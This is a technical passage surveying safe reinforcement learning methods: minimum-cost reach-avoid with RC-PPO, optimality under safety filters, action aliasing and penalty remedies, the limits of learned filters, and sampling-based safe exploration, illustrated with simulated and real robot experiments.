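A reach-avoid value function doesn't distinguish a route that drains a robot's battery from one that barely uses it. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) studies agents that must reach a goal safely while keeping a cost, such as energy use, as low as possible. The usual approach subtracts a weighted cost from a goal reward, but the paper gives an example in which no weight produces the best policy.

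The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability:

| Start | Action | Outcome | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Goal 3 | 30 | 20 |
| B | Right | No goal | 0 | 0 |

Going left from both states always reaches a goal, at an average cost of 20. If cost has weight w, the agent goes left from A only if 10 − 10w exceeds 20 − 20w, which requires w above 1. It goes left from B only if 20 − 30w is positive, which requires w below ⅔, so no weight makes it go left from both states.

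A cost limit also fails. With the average cost capped at 20, the agent maximizes its average reward by always going right from A and going left from B two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is 16.7, compared with 15 for the best policy, but it misses the goal in a third of the episodes that start in B.

The example depends on unequal goal rewards. If every goal gave a reward of 20, any positive weight below ⅔ would give the right policy. Even with equal rewards, discounting can bring the conflict back. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent incurs the full cost of its route at the first step. From one state, a 10-step route has a cost of 10 and a 50-step route has a cost of 2. The agent chooses the 50-step route only if the goal reward is below about 26.5. From another state, the goal is one step away at a cost of 30, so the agent goes there only if the reward exceeds 30. No single goal reward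 makes the agent choose the 50-step route from the first state and go to the goal from the second.

So and colleagues treat reaching the goal as a constraint instead. They add two variables to the state: a flag that records any violation, and the remaining budget, which falls by the cost of each step. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal without a violation and within the budget. Their algorithm, RC-PPO, learns one policy for a range of starting budgets, then searches for the smallest budget that still lets the agent succeed from its current state. In the example, that budget is 10 from A and 30 from B. Sun and colleagues also included the cost so far in the state, but in their method the designer had to choose the budget.

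In the 2024 tests on six simulated tasks, the competing algorithms rarely reached the goal when only arrival earned a reward. Potential-based shaping brought the best of them up to RC-PPO's success rate, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower. RC-PPO saved energy on a pendulum task by swinging back and forth for longer. In a wind field, it first flew a drone downwind, which shortened the trip and reduced the cost. To check whether poor settings explained the gap, So and colleagues ran ordinary PPO with a grid of goal rewards, penalties and cost weights. RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs these settings produced.

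The theory behind RC-PPO assumes deterministic dynamics. In a noise test on the pendulum, RC-PPO still had the lowest cost, but by a smaller margin. Its additional cost rose from 35 to 133 under the larger noise, while the lowest cost among the other methods that reliably reached the goal rose from 92 to 150. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to random dynamics, though its practical algorithm does not enforce safe arrival at every iteration.

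RC-PPO may also give a safe policy and an unsafe one the same value when no policy can reach the goal. With the wall between cells 4 and 5, an agent that stays in cell 4 and one that walks from there into the drop both have a closest approach of 2, so the value function ranks them equally. The agent therefore needs separate protection when the goal is out of reach.

### Training behind a safety filter

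A safety filter can provide this protection during training, as the backup policy does in RECREG. But replacing the learning algorithm's proposed actions might keep the agent from finding the best policy.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. Apart from technical conditions, their theorem assumes the following:

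- Every training episode starts in the viability kernel.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.
- The filter is perfect. It allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in the kernel, and replaces every other action with one that is.

The agent then stays safe throughout training, whatever actions the algorithm proposes, just as any sequence of allowed actions is safe under Perkins and Barto's restriction. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy is within ε of the best filtered return, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

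The optimality result holds because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged. The best safe policy therefore remains available, and the agent cannot carry out unsafe behaviour that would earn a higher return. In the corridor with step costs and γ = 0.9, suppose the filter replaces "left" in cell 2 with "stay". Proposing "left" once and then walking to the goal has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−3.439) = −4.095, while walking there immediately has a return of −3.439. The agent therefore walks straight to the goal, as it did with a failure budget of zero.

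A filter that is too strict can still make the task impossible, for example by keeping the agent in cell 3 forever. The theorem also requires certainty. If every action carried even a tiny chance of a fall, the kernel would be empty.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They trained soft actor-critic behind two filters. One used a learned value function to evaluate each action. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a complete stop.

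There were no violations in either task with the simulation-based filter. The value-based filter made some errors but led to fewer violations than either constrained policy optimisation or soft actor-critic with termination at each violation. The final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so carrying out the whole process on a real car could still involve failures.

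The theorem doesn't determine how fast learning converges. Training with the simulation-based filter converged in far fewer steps than the other methods on Circle, but the gain was smaller on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving faster around the circle often leads towards the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts, whereas the shortest path to a fixed goal often avoids the obstacles anyway. They leave the rate of convergence under filtering to future work.

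### When several proposals become one action

A filter can also slow learning by hiding the differences between proposed actions. Suppose a robot can choose any speed from 0 to 10, but in a narrow passage the filter caps it at 4 and the best speed is 3. Proposals of 5, 8 and 10 all become 4 and earn the same reward. An algorithm that proposes 8 gets no indication that it should slow down unless it tries a speed below 4.

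*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If several unsafe actions lie straight out from the same point on the boundary of the safe actions, the filter replaces them all with that boundary action, so their values are identical. The paper calls this action aliasing. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated value as the action changes, but among these actions the slope towards the boundary is zero.

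The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, the value function is flat over unsafe proposals. If it is the last layer of the policy, the value function covers only safe actions, but the filter has zero slope in the direction straight towards the boundary, because moving an unsafe proposal that way doesn't change the filter's output.

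Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value. For some algorithms with random policies, the updates are also identical, but with deterministic policies, learning can differ between the designs. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. A learned value function is never perfectly flat, and its errors can smooth the transition at the boundary enough to guide the agent.

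A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 0.1 and a speed limit of 4, proposing a speed of 8 incurs a penalty of 1.6, while proposing 5 incurs only 0.1, so the penalty encourages the agent to slow down. In principle, this doesn't rule out the best behaviour, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action that the filter would have chosen. But a policy that adds random variation to its actions can't avoid the penalty completely near the boundary, so a large weight may make the agent too cautious.

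In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured how severe aliasing can become. They trained soft actor-critic to control a pole on a cart behind a filter, and 4 of 10 runs never learned. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the range of proposed actions to a single action. The estimated value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

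At a penalty weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered, with returns of 134 to 137 and no violations. At a weight of 1, one recovered only partly. Training the value function on proposed actions also mattered. When Kushwaha and Biron kept the penalty but trained on executed actions instead, 1 run in 10 still stalled.

Aliasing can produce a policy that depends on its filter for safety. If the filter replaced "left" in cell 2 with "right", the two proposals would have the same value, and the agent might learn to propose "left". This would cause harm only if someone removed the filter. The penalty breaks such ties in favour of the safe proposal. Kushwaha and Biron's policies for simulated drones were nearly safe with the filter switched off. In each task, at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on average.

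*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies that several agents can use without a filter. It warns that aliasing can make an algorithm overvalue unsafe proposals that the filter corrected. The policy therefore learns to imitate the executed safe actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. The value function also learns only from executed actions, so the algorithm never estimates the value of an untested unsafe proposal.

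### How far real filters fall short

Kushwaha and Biron's results also show how hard it is to build the perfect filter that the theorem assumes. Their filter predicts each action's effect with a learned model and keeps a safety margin for the model's errors. They set the margin to cover 95% of the errors in their original data, but on a three-dimensional drone tracking task, it covered a median of only 31% of the errors for the trained policies.

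The original data came from a policy with very little random variation, so the model couldn't separate the effects of the actions from those of the state. It even predicted that one of the drone's four motors would have the opposite effect to its real one. Collecting data with much more random variation raised median coverage to 88–96% on the drone tasks.

Even an accurate model can't compensate for motors that are too weak. When Kushwaha and Biron made the simulated drone 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional test episode. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's standard physical model gave the same result. The drone's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra mass used up half of that margin.

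A filter also protects only the limits that the designer builds into it. On the three-dimensional tracking task, the filtered drone never broke a protected limit under normal conditions, but it broke other limits on speed, angle or rotation in 12.6% of steps. Methods trained with a cost function that covered every limit had no such violations. A designer can use a filter for the limits it can enforce and a cost function in training for the rest.

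### Safe sets that grow during learning

If the designer doesn't know the dynamics well enough to build a filter, the agent can start with a few policies that are known to be safe and add others as it learns. Unlike the optimistic agents that Koenig and Simmons analysed, it has to assume that an untried action may be dangerous.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, represent this uncertainty with many possible models of the dynamics. Before each episode, their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that passes two tests:

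- In every sampled model, its expected cost stays below the budget by a set margin.
- It visits states and actions where the dynamics are still uncertain enough for the agent to learn something.

After each episode, the algorithm uses the new data to narrow the models, so more policies can pass the safety test. When no safe policy is informative enough to pass the second test, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

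The safety guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real dynamics. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. If the chance were one in a million, about 3 million samples would be needed. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples required by their theory can be large, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

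The margin covers the remaining difference between the closest sample and reality. For a given difference, the margin grows with the square of the episode's length.

They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries meets the expected-cost budget and exploration stops after a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes that the dynamics satisfy a smoothness condition, that the noise is normally distributed, and that at least one policy is safe under every initially plausible model. Exploration ends because each informative episode reduces the uncertainty, and the smoothness assumptions limit how much there is left to learn. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward.

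The final policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the best policy only among the safe policies that are reachable from an initial safe policy. A policy is reachable if a series of gradual changes leads to it and every policy along the way keeps its cost below the budget by a margin.

Suppose a car starts with a policy that passes an obstacle on the left, but passing on the right would be faster. Gradually changing the first route into the second would produce policies that drive into the obstacle. The car can learn more about the ground near the left-hand route, but it may have no data about the ground on the right. If even one sampled model predicts too high a cost there, the algorithm rejects the right-hand route. The car can then stop exploring without ever trying that route, even though the route is safe.

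The separation is not always permanent, since a narrow passage may connect two regions when the safety margin is small but not when it is large. A smaller margin requires more accurate models, and therefore more samples and more episodes. Prior knowledge can also help. With a good map of the right-hand side, that route could be safe in every sampled model from the start.

On two simulated swing-up tasks, with five seeds each, the algorithm met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best performance. A version that checked the limit only in the average model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, the full algorithm learned faster than an earlier method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

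Vignola and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a barrier of tyres. They started from recorded driving data and used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. Across three seeds, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that relied on the average estimate had higher collision costs during training.

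The guarantee covers only the expected cost of an episode. It also assumes that every episode has a fixed length and that the agent can start over after each one, which may require a manual reset on a real robot.
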